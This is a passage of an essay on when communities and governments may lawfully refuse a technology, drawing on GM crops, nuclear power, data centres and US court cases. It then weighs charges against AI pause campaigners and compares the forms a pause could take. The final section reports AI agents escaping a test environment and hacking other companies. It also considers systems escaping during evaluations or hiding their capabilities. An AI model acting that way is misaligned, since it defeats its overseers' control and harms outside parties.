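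2. If the company does insist, or the country has not asked, the country can pass a ban of its own on compelling grounds. These include land use, town planning, farming policy, effects on society and the economy, and keeping GM material out of other products.

Public policy is another permitted ground for the second kind of ban, but a country can't rely on it alone. The ban must also be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and it may not conflict with the EU's assessment of the environmental risks. A country can therefore give protecting its traditional landscape as a reason, but it can't justify the ban by declaring that the EU's scientists were wrong about safety. Neither route lets a country stop people from importing or buying the crop.

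Roger's *In the Public Interest?* reports that Norway, which is outside the EU but takes part in its single market, already had a similar freedom to refuse GM products on social grounds.

Nineteen countries used the first route in 2015 to exclude MON 810, a maize that produces its own insecticide. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016) lists them: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia and the United Kingdom. Belgium asked to exclude the maize only from Wallonia, and the United Kingdom only from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Germany still allowed cultivation for research. Monsanto, the company that held the approval, objected to none of these requests.

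That cost Monsanto little at the time. AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015) reported that none of the five countries then growing GM maize had opted out. So the 2015 exclusions are good evidence that European governments wanted the power to refuse a crop without proving it dangerous, but little evidence of how well a country's reasons would hold if a company challenged them.

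An Italian farmer, Giorgio Fidenato, fought the ban by planting the maize anyway, and the authorities fined him and ordered him to destroy it. In February 2026 the EU's highest court upheld the procedure. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of GMOs* (2026), the judges gave lawmakers wide discretion because growing GM crops involves complex assessments and has political, economic and social effects. They also treated Monsanto's silence as tacit consent and concluded that a country needs to justify its refusal only when the company objects.

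This is a sensible answer to a complaint from Monsanto, but Fidenato had not consented to anything. A company may not think the loss of a small market is worth a lawsuit, but a farmer there loses the right to grow the crop on his own land.

### Economic laws in the United States

American courts judge most economic laws by a lenient standard called rational-basis review, under which a law is constitutional if it has a rational connection to a legitimate aim. In 1923 Congress banned interstate shipments of filled milk, a cheap mixture of skimmed milk and vegetable oil. Dairy farmers, whose butter and cream competed with the oil, had campaigned for the ban. The Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), presuming that what people knew at the time gave Congress a reasonable basis for it.

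The Court went further in *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955). Oklahoma had forbidden opticians to fit old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices accepted that the rule might often be a "needless, wasteful requirement" but held that the legislature should decide whether it was worth having. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Court added that lawmakers may act on rational speculation, without evidence or data. Whoever challenges the law must refute every reason that could conceivably support it, including reasons the legislature never considered.

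Under this test, Congress could restrict AI training without proving that any system had hurt anyone. Fears about unemployment or loss of control would probably be enough, and an AI company challenging the law would have to show that those fears could not rationally support it. That reverses the burden of proof in the libertarian objection to a pause. Judges would apply a stricter test if they decided the law restricted a fundamental right, for instance because they regarded training a model as a kind of speech.

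A desire to hurt an unpopular group is not a legitimate aim for a law. In *Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Court struck down a Texas city's refusal to permit a home for people with intellectual disabilities. The city had refused partly because neighbours disliked the idea. A law meant only to punish AI engineers would be open to the same challenge, but no similar rule protects a product from people who dislike it.

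A law can also lose its rational basis. In 1972, almost half a century after Congress passed the filled milk law, a federal court in Illinois stopped the government from enforcing it against a company called Milnot, because very similar products were by then on sale across the country.

### California's ban on some pork

In 2018 Californians voted for Proposition 12. It banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept with too little room to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, and from those pigs' offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost would fall on farmers in other states, who could not vote on it. Two farming groups sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*.

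The groups relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which states may not unduly restrict trade with one another even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. They did not claim that the ban was irrational. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), they admitted that it treated Californian farmers no better than anyone else. The justices refused to hold that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere, noting that almost every state law affects people outside the state.

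The farming groups also argued that the cost to farmers outweighed the benefit to Californians. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that judges have no way to weigh a moral benefit against a financial cost, and that in a democracy the people and their representatives should make such choices. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Two more voted to uphold the ban because the groups had not shown a substantial burden on trade between states. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) says six justices thought courts can still weigh costs against benefits in such cases.

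So the ruling does not mean that moral disapproval will save every state law from challenge. Congress could also override California by passing a national law on pork. Proposition 12 and the seal ban are unusual moral laws because their supporters could point to animals in pain, and even Mill thought the state should punish cruelty to animals. Neither case involved people who objected to a product but could not name a person or animal it hurt.

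### Lawsuits over harm that has not happened

A private person who wants a judge to stop a project has a much harder time. If smoke from a factory ruins a neighbour's garden, she can sue for nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with her use of her land. If the factory doesn't exist yet, she has to sue for anticipatory nuisance. Courts usually require her to show that the factory is highly likely to cause serious injury, and some demand near certainty.

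In *Nicholson v. Connecticut Half-Way House* (1966), residents of a street in Hartford tried to stop a charity from opening a home for men on parole. They feared crime and falling house prices. A lower court ruled for them, but Connecticut's highest court reversed because their fears were speculative and the charity had not yet done anything on the property that hurt them.

The residents of Wilsonville, Illinois, had better evidence. A company was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine at the edge of the village, and experts testified that the ground could sink and let the chemicals escape. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court found that serious injury was highly probable and upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, although no disaster had yet happened. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the required probability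 should fall as the possible harm gets worse.

Ryan's rule resembles how people buy insurance, and it would help someone who fears that AI could kill everyone. But a court might dismiss that person's case before considering the rule. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle them to sue.

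Courts have good reason to be stricter with private lawsuits than with legislatures. One frightened neighbour can bring a lawsuit, but a law needs a majority of legislators, who can hear from everyone it will affect and can be voted out. Losing a lawsuit therefore doesn't mean that a campaigner's fears are foolish, and she may need to take them to a legislature instead.

### Refusing nuclear power

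By 1978 Austria had finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, but had not switched it on. Parliament passed a law to allow it to operate and put the law to a national referendum. On 5 November, 50.5 percent of voters rejected it, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. The plant never opened. In December parliament banned generating electricity from nuclear fission in Austria unless another referendum approved it.

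Voters could reject the Zwentendorf plant without anyone proving in court that it would hurt people, and without agreeing on their reasons. Some feared an accident or worried about the waste. Others probably wanted to embarrass Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant and had hinted that he might resign if he lost. He stayed in office, and his party won an absolute majority the following year.

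Publicly owned utilities had paid for Zwentendorf, so Austrian voters were mostly deciding what to do with their own power station. That made their refusal easier to justify than a ban on a private company's plant would have been. But the refusal carried some danger for others, because the utilities later built a coal-fired plant at nearby Dürnrohr, and its smoke also reached people who had not voted no.

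California used a different argument against nuclear power. In 1976 it banned new nuclear plants until officials found that the federal government had approved a way to dispose of the waste permanently. Only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so the utilities argued that the state had no power to pass the law. California would have lost if it had said it was protecting people from radiation, but it said it was worried about cost. Plants with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for them. The Supreme Court accepted this explanation and upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

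### Towns and data centres

Many Americans now have to decide whether to refuse the data centres that AI runs in. A large one can use as much electricity as a city, and neighbours also object to the noise, water use and loss of farmland. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, halted data centre applications for a year after residents protested against a project whose eventual user was secret. The same month, the council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a data centre called Project Blue. The developer then changed the design and pursued the project outside the city limits.

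Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion in American data center projects that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition between late March and June 2025. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. Delays and cancellations often have several causes, so neither count measures the effect of opposition alone.

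In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large new data centres. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project planned for a former paper mill in the town of Jay. She was concerned about jobs in the town and did not dispute the state's power to pause construction.

American towns can usually pause construction while they write new planning rules, without proving that a particular building would injure anyone. *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) concerned two moratoria that stopped landowners near Lake Tahoe from building for 32 months while the agency studied how to keep development from clouding the lake. The landowners argued that the government had in effect taken their property and had to pay for it. The Supreme Court held that a temporary halt does not automatically require payment, although it said that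 one lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

State law can still prevent a town from refusing a project. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted four to one against rezoning farmland for a data centre campus. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued within days, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning. Michigan towns generally may not completely exclude a land use with a demonstrated need. In October the board settled and let the project proceed in return for site restrictions and money for farmland, fire services and other local causes. No court decided whether the refusal was lawful. A small township may settle even when it has a good case, because it can't afford to lose.

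Opponents can use the courts too. In August 2025 residents won a case against the rezoning for a huge group of data centres in Prince William County, Virginia. The judge cancelled the rezoning because officials had not given proper public notice before the vote, which broke rules that protected the residents' chance to object. She did not find that the data centres would harm anyone.

### What each refusal needs

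| Who refuses | What they must show | What can defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| A WTO member, on health grounds | A risk assessment, or too little evidence to make one | Undue delay, or findings by its own scientists |
| A WTO member, on moral grounds | That its people hold the moral view and the ban serves it | Arbitrary exceptions |
| An EU country refusing a GM crop | Nothing, if the company stays silent; otherwise a compelling ground | Conflict with the EU's risk assessment, or an excessive ban |
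| Congress or a US state | A conceivable rational aim | A fundamental right, or, for a state, bias against outsiders or a conflicting federal law |
| Austrian voters in 1978 | Nothing | A later vote |
| An American town | Usually a planning reason and a fair procedure | State law |
| A private neighbour who sues | That serious injury is highly likely | Speculative evidence |

Public bodies usually need less evidence of harm to block a technology than private people do, but they must follow fair procedures and avoid favouring their own businesses. Those requirements matter even to someone who thinks a community may refuse whatever it likes, because a town that bans data centres but exempts a relative of the mayor is not simply choosing how it wants to live.

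A government that refuses a technology because it is dangerous often has to prove more than one that cites morals, money or scenery, which is an odd result for people who sincerely fear the technology. National bans on GM products in Europe failed because the risk assessments did not support them, while the EU's ban on seal products, which rested on moral grounds, needed no risk assessment. California could refuse nuclear plants for economic reasons but not for safety reasons.

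This arrangement makes some sense, because scientists can test a claim that maize is poisonous, and in a shared market it is better for one body to do so than for nineteen countries to do it separately. But the arrangement also tempts governments to disguise their reasons. If officials believe that a technology could kill people but tell a court that they are worried about the landscape, voters cannot judge the real argument.

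### Lawful and just

When courts defer to legislatures, they decide who should make a choice, not whether the choice is good. In *Lee Optical*, the justices upheld an Oklahoma law that they suspected was wasteful. A legislator deciding whether to vote for that law could not have settled the question by saying the Court would uphold it, and the opticians would still have wanted to know why they should lose their customers.

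Courts have also permitted terrible things. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilise a young woman, Carrie Buck, against her will. The state had labelled her feeble-minded. It had followed a legal procedure, but most people now think it did her a grave wrong.

It would also be a mistake to conclude from these defeats that the opposition was illegitimate. The WTO panel found that Europe had been too slow in handling 24 GM products, but not that Europeans had wronged American farmers by being cautious. Hartford residents failed to stop the home for parolees because their evidence was weak, but that did not make it wrong for them to be afraid or to ask the city council for help.

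The precedents show that a legislature can often lawfully refuse a technology without proving that it harms anyone. Mill was writing about what the law should be, so they do not refute him. One can accept his principle and still say that the filled milk ban was constitutional but unjust. Critics of the principle can cite Zwentendorf as an example of a country deciding how it wanted to live, but they need a separate argument that Austrians were entitled to do so, because the result of the vote does not establish that.

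The cases are also weaker precedents for a global ban than for a local one. Spanish farmers went on growing the maize that Italy refused, pork producers could still sell to other states, and other countries kept their reactors running. Nobody could opt out of a worldwide halt, so its supporters would owe a stronger justification to people who wanted the technology than St. Charles owed to a developer who could build in the next county.

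## Charges against pause campaigners: calls for violence and hidden interests

A treaty to halt frontier AI would need a way to deal with a country that refuses to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, proposed one in TIME in March 2023, and critics have accused pause campaigners of calling for violence ever since. Critics also say that demands for limits on AI serve business interests.

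### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky (2023) wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* just after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking for a six-month pause. He said he had not signed the letter because it asked for too little. He expected that if anyone used anything like current methods to build an AI much smarter than people, everyone on Earth would die.

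He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI, and to track every GPU sold. He also wanted them to cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and to lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. The rules would apply to armed forces too, and international agreements would keep the work from moving abroad. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also said nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to make large training runs less likely.

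Yudkowsky's defenders describe the airstrike as a last resort. That is a reasonable reading, but the passage goes from tracking chips to the possibility of war without mentioning warnings or sanctions.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical disaster more than the nuclear war his own proposals might cause. The headline slightly overstates his position, since he asked countries to accept some risk of nuclear war, not to start one. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen wrote that people who fear AI were demanding precautions that might require "large amounts of physical violence and death".

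Yudkowsky had already replied to this kind of criticism in a note he added to the article the day after it appeared. He said that laws and treaties depend on force, and that people who support them should be honest about the harm that enforcing them may cause.

### The attacks at Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. It injured nobody, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, the same day. Prosecutors say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill the people inside. Barr (2026), in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*, reported that gunfire struck the house within days of the firebombing.

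Moreno-Gama faces state charges including attempted murder and attempted arson, as well as federal charges. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). In June, police were looking for a woman they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). In July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

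Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's online forum about two years earlier and written about 34 messages there. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports PauseAI's statement that he had no role in the group. PauseAI said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026), he wrote in December that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI removed him from the forum after the attack. The Future of Life Institute also condemned the violence.

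Thirty-four messages on a public forum are weak evidence that PauseAI influenced the attacker, since he may have joined because he was already afraid. The moderator's warning is some evidence that the group discouraged violence, but it doesn't show that the campaigners' ideas had nothing to do with the attack. If The Decoder is right about the motive, he feared what they fear, as do some of the people who build AI. In May 2023 Altman himself signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so anyone who calls such warnings incitement must also accuse Altman of it.

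### Is a law's enforcement clause a call for violence?

Days after the attack, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, asked to debate someone who thought that people worried about extinction had called for violence. John Alioto, an AI engineer who has worked at Microsoft and Google, accepted. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, they agreed that the attack was inexcusable, and Alioto did not hold Yudkowsky responsible for it, but they disagreed about the TIME article.

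Shapira argued that the proposed treaty could play out in many ways, and that in most of them countries sign it, nobody dares to break it and nobody gets hurt. Force is used only in the case where a country ignores every warning, and he thought it misleading to describe the whole proposal by that case. He compared the treaty to a rule that guards may shoot someone who is about to blow up a dam. A person who supports the rule wants the dam to be safe and does not want anyone shot.

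Alioto answered that airstrikes are violent and people work in data centres, so asking for airstrikes is a call for violence, even if the violence would be lawful and justified. He said the same about the guards at the dam. But he would not have objected if Yudkowsky had asked for "sufficient enforcement" or even "military intervention", and he accepted that either phrase could cover an airstrike.

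Given that concession, much of Alioto's complaint is about wording. If two treaties permit the same bombing, the one that mentions bombs gives voters a better chance to object. Shapira also had a practical reason for being explicit. If the penalty for breaking the treaty were a billion dollars a year, a country that expected to get rich from superintelligence might pay it.

Alioto is right that people who support an enforcement clause have to answer for it. Every law ultimately relies on force, but the amount varies greatly. Someone who supports Yudkowsky's treaty has to plan for deaths, unlike someone who supports parking fines, so she owes a much stronger justification. That doesn't mean she advocates violence, which normally means urging people to attack someone. We don't say that a voter advocates violence because she wants her country to defend itself, even though she knows that soldiers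 may kill people if another country invades.

### Countries that never signed

Alioto's strongest argument was that Yudkowsky wrote about a country *outside* the agreement, while Shapira kept describing an airstrike against a country that had broken a treaty. As Alioto put it, if France had not signed, the allies might bomb a data centre in Paris. In a 2023 comment on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader made the same objection, saying that the proposal went well beyond a treaty "with teeth".

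Shapira partly conceded this. He said that if only the United States and China signed and then bombed Russian or French data centres, that would not be much of an international treaty, and one could call it lawless.

International law supports the concession. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the United Nations Charter forbids countries to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. When Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 because it feared that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The Council can, however, impose duties on countries that have rejected a treaty. In 2006 it ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons, although North Korea had announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council could in principle ban large training runs everywhere,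 but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto the ban.

It is harder to say whether bombing a non-signatory could be morally right. A country that refuses to sign a treaty on river pollution still has no right to poison its neighbours' water. If a training run really endangers everyone, the government that allows it can't complain merely that it never agreed to stop. But the argument against imposing risk without consent also applies to bombing, which would expose billions of people with no say in the decision to the danger of nuclear war.

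Suppose a strike has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion people. That is 20 million deaths on average, so the strike would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points (20 million divided by 8 billion) to save more lives than it took. Someone who thinks as Yudkowsky does may readily believe that it would. But one strike would achieve much less if the country rebuilt its data centre underground, and the intelligence might be wrong, as it was in 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have.

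Campaigners can therefore reject Yudkowsky's clause and still want a treaty. They could ask for inspections, sanctions and controls on chips, with force only if the Security Council authorised it. They would then have to admit that a powerful country might get away with refusing.

### Does fear of extinction justify private violence?

Near the end of the debate, Shapira raised an argument he attributed to the writer Sarah Haider. If she believed that AI would probably kill everyone, she would call for violence or at least condone it, so people who say they believe this should do the same or admit that they don't believe it. Alioto first called the argument valid. When Shapira explained that it was about attacks like the one on Altman's home, Alioto rejected it "categorically", saying that people are not responsible for what others with the same beliefs do. As Shapira noticed, Alioto was answering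 a different question, because a person may bear no responsibility for an attack and still be inconsistent in condemning it.

The argument fails because it leaves out most of what would justify using force to protect other people. The force must be necessary, have a good chance of preventing the harm, and do no more damage than it prevents. An attack on one executive would not stop his company, let alone its competitors in several countries. It would also turn people against the campaign. The political scientist Omar Wasow found in *Agenda Seeding* (2020) that peaceful Black-led protests in the 1960s raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

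These reasons depend on whether violence works, and a desperate person may think his case is the exception. A better reason is that he could be wrong about the danger and has given nobody else a chance to check. Many Americans believe that abortion kills hundreds of thousands of children a year, yet nearly all of them reject bombing clinics. They can sincerely hold that belief and still think people who disagree about killing must settle the matter through laws, because otherwise anyone who was certain enough could decide on his own whom to kill.

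The same reason helps to distinguish an enforced treaty from a firebomb. Under a treaty, everyone knows in advance what is forbidden, a government can avoid the penalty by stopping, and other people can examine the evidence before anyone acts. An executive who is attacked at home has broken no such rule. A reader commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* on LessWrong wrote that the proposals look deranged if the risk is about 1 percent, but that at 50 percent everyone would support a war on the machines. That may be true of what governments should do, but it does not follow that a private citizen may use violence.

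### American law on incitement

In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a leader of the Ku Klux Klan, told a rally in Ohio that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence for political ends. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if

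1. he means to incite or produce lawless action,
2. the action would be imminent, and
3. his words are likely to produce it.

The Court applied this rule to a boycott in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had stopped buying from white merchants in 1966 to demand racial equality. Charles Evers, an NAACP official, told a crowd that if anyone was caught going into the stores, "we're gonna break your damn neck". Some people attacked boycott-breakers, but weeks or months after his speech. The merchants sued and won more than a million dollars in the Mississippi courts.

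The Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that the Constitution protected Evers's speech because no violence had followed promptly, and that the merchants could recover only losses caused by violence, not by the peaceful boycott. To hold a member of a group liable for other members' violence, the merchants would have had to show that the group itself had unlawful aims and that the member specifically intended to further them.

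Yudkowsky's article falls far short of incitement by this standard. In it, he asked governments to make and enforce an agreement, and the attack on Altman's home came three years later. PauseAI is not liable simply because the accused man used its forum. The law would treat a member differently if he threatened an executive or urged an angry crowd outside the executive's house to break in. Mill drew nearly the same line with his example of the corn dealer.

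### Rhetoric and political violence

Legally protected speech can still make violence more likely. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed people political advertisements that differed only in whether they used mild metaphors of violence, such as "fighting" for a cause. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. But Kalmoe measured attitudes, and very few people who express such support ever attack anyone. Sean Westwood and colleagues found in *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence* (2022) that vague questions and inattentive respondents inflate survey estimates of that support.

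In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when hostility to refugees rose on the Facebook page of a far-right German party, attacks on refugees increased more in towns where more people used Facebook. The link disappeared during local internet outages, which is good evidence that social media was contributing to the violence. But those posts attacked a group of people, whereas Yudkowsky was describing how governments might enforce a treaty. The study is more relevant to campaigners who portray engineers as monsters than to those who explain a policy.

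In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 lone-actor terrorists. About a third had a history of mental illness or personality disorder, and in nearly two-thirds of cases, friends or relatives knew beforehand that the person intended to act. Campaign groups therefore have good reason to watch their forums and to report threats as well as ban the people who make them.

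This evidence supports part of Alioto's advice. Some of the people reading campaigners' warnings that AI may kill everyone are unwell, so campaigners should say just as clearly that attacking people is wrong. The evidence does not show that campaigners should keep quiet about extinction, because if the warning is true, people need to hear it. Their opponents should take the same care. When Andreessen calls slowing AI "a form of murder", an unstable reader could take that as a reason to attack a regulator.

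### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now ran a rival company, xAI, was suing to stop OpenAI from changing from a non-profit into a more conventional business. OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of its other critics, and NBC News reported that it had sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profit groups. One was the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had given $10 million in 2015. Most of the others were not campaigning for a pause.

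Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. It demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist and congressional office his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had supported Elon Musk's side in court, so it was fair to ask who was funding the group. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode.

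Kwon had a point about funding. If a company secretly pays a charity to attack its competitor, officials may mistake a business dispute for public concern. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking for messages about a state bill. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to reveal its members' names, because disclosure might make people afraid to join. That case was about a government's demand, not a private lawsuit, but a small group that has to pay lawyers and hand over its conversations may also decide not to criticize a company.

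Even proof of Musk's funding would not have shown that the critics were mistaken. The attorneys general reviewing OpenAI's restructuring could read the company's documents and judge for themselves whether the plan protected its charitable mission.

### Regulatory capture

In November 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation for companies that build frontier AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported that December in *AI leaders beg*. The economist George Stigler made this idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by arguing that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For example, an established company may welcome an expensive safety test that it can afford and a new competitor can't.

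Andreessen had made a broader version of the charge in his 2023 essay, borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it let them sell illegal alcohol at high prices. Andreessen thought calls to regulate AI also came from sincere believers and from company heads who hoped regulation would protect them from competition. He added that anyone who earns a salary from spreading fear of AI is probably a bootlegger.

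The story shows that a law can have greedy supporters, which does not make the law bad. If alcohol was ruining families, the bootleggers' profits were a reason to design the ban carefully or to try a tax instead. So it makes sense to ask who would benefit from each proposed limit on AI, instead of treating them all as the same scheme.

A halt to frontier training would suit the leading companies much less than a licence that only they could afford. It would stop newcomers from overtaking them, but it would also keep them from selling better models while rivals caught up to the limit. Companies that are behind have more to gain. Musk signed the open letter for a six-month pause in March 2023, the same month he set up xAI. The pause would have held back OpenAI, which had the most powerful model, while a new competitor hired staff and bought chips. That is a good reason to suspect Musk's motives,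 but it isn't evidence about how dangerous the next model would have been.

### When a speaker's interests matter

If a tobacco company's accountant finds a mistake in a health ministry's figures, the figures are wrong whoever pays him. Interests matter more when we have to take someone's word. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles. Among reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13 percent of the others. A reader who could not check the studies herself had good reason to ask who had paid the reviewer.

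The same test applies to everyone in the dispute about AI. If a company says its private tests found a model safe, outsiders should want someone independent to repeat them, but they can judge for themselves the company's argument that an American pause would let China take the lead. Elmore's organisation depends on donations from people who fear AI, so her reports of how strangers react at protests deserve some caution, but this doesn't weaken her argument that developers should have to prove safety. A salary can also result from a belief rather than cause it, since people who think AI is dangerous tend to look for work opposing it, just as people who think it will cure diseases go to work for AI companies.

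Sacks has interests too. The New York Times reported in 2025 that he had kept stakes in hundreds of technology companies while advising the White House, though he denied any conflict of interest. Those stakes don't refute his criticism of Amodei, just as Amodei's shares in Anthropic don't refute the plan. Lawmakers can read the plan and work out which companies could comply with it.

Money matters most when the spender hides what he wants. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. Voters can weigh such groups' arguments that fifty different state laws would cripple small companies, or that companies should have to publish their safety tests. But when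 Alex Bores, the sponsor of a New York AI safety law, ran for Congress, a group linked to Leading the Future ran advertisements about his former employer's work for the immigration agency ICE. Voters needed to know who had paid for the advertisements because nothing in them suggested that the dispute was about AI.

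## What the arguments support for pausing frontier AI

Campaigners who want to stop AI development do not all want to stop the same thing. They usually make one of four demands.

1. A conditional pause would let companies carry on until tests showed that an AI system was dangerous. They would then have to stop until they had dealt with the danger.
2. An indefinite global pause would stop everyone from training stronger frontier systems now, with no date for starting again.
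3. A ban on superintelligence would leave ordinary AI alone.
4. A permanent ban on AGI would last even if researchers later found a way to make it safe.

Advocates of a pause give three kinds of grounds. The first, "we do not want it," needs no evidence of danger. The second, "it could hurt me," needs credible evidence of a serious risk, but not certainty. The third, proof of harm, needs evidence so strong that a fair-minded developer would have to accept it.

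Anyone may campaign for any of the four on any of these grounds, because a petition forces nobody to do anything. The grounds matter most when a legislature decides whether to enact a law. To enforce that law at home, an inspector would have to show that a company had broken it, but would not have to defend the reasons for it. A police officer likewise has to show that a driver was speeding, not that speed limits save lives.

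| Law | "We do not want it" | "It could hurt me" | Proof of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | Not enough, because only danger triggers the pause | Enough to pass the law | Needed only to start the pause, and then from tests |
| Indefinite global pause | Not enough to bind people abroad | Enough to begin, but not to continue without review | Enough while the danger lasts |
| Ban on superintelligence | Enough at home, if majorities may choose what kind of society to have | Enough if the risk is large and a ban would lower it | Enough while the danger lasts |
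| Permanent ban on AGI | Enough at home on the same view, but only while people go on refusing | Not enough, because AGI might become safe | Enough only if no future version could be safe |

### Pausing when tests show danger

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as possible, hosted a week-long debate on pausing AI. One contributor argued for a conditional pause. For example, regulators might test whether an AI could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. If it could do 80 percent of the steps this requires 80 percent of the time, its developer would have to pause.

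The contributor thought most people could accept the principle "if an AI system would be very dangerous, don't build it", so this proposal would win wider support than a halt to all AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. No company would have to stop anything it was already doing, and safety researchers would have stronger models to study when the pause began. The contributor also expected more people to want a pause as the evidence of danger became easier to see.

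That last prediction has held up fairly well. OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow development.

The incident also exposes a weakness in the proposal. The principle forbids building a dangerous system, but the contributor wanted regulators to test a system after its developer had trained it, and a system that can escape might do so during the test. The contributor's answer was to set the trigger well below the dangerous level, which works only if the system can't hide its capabilities.

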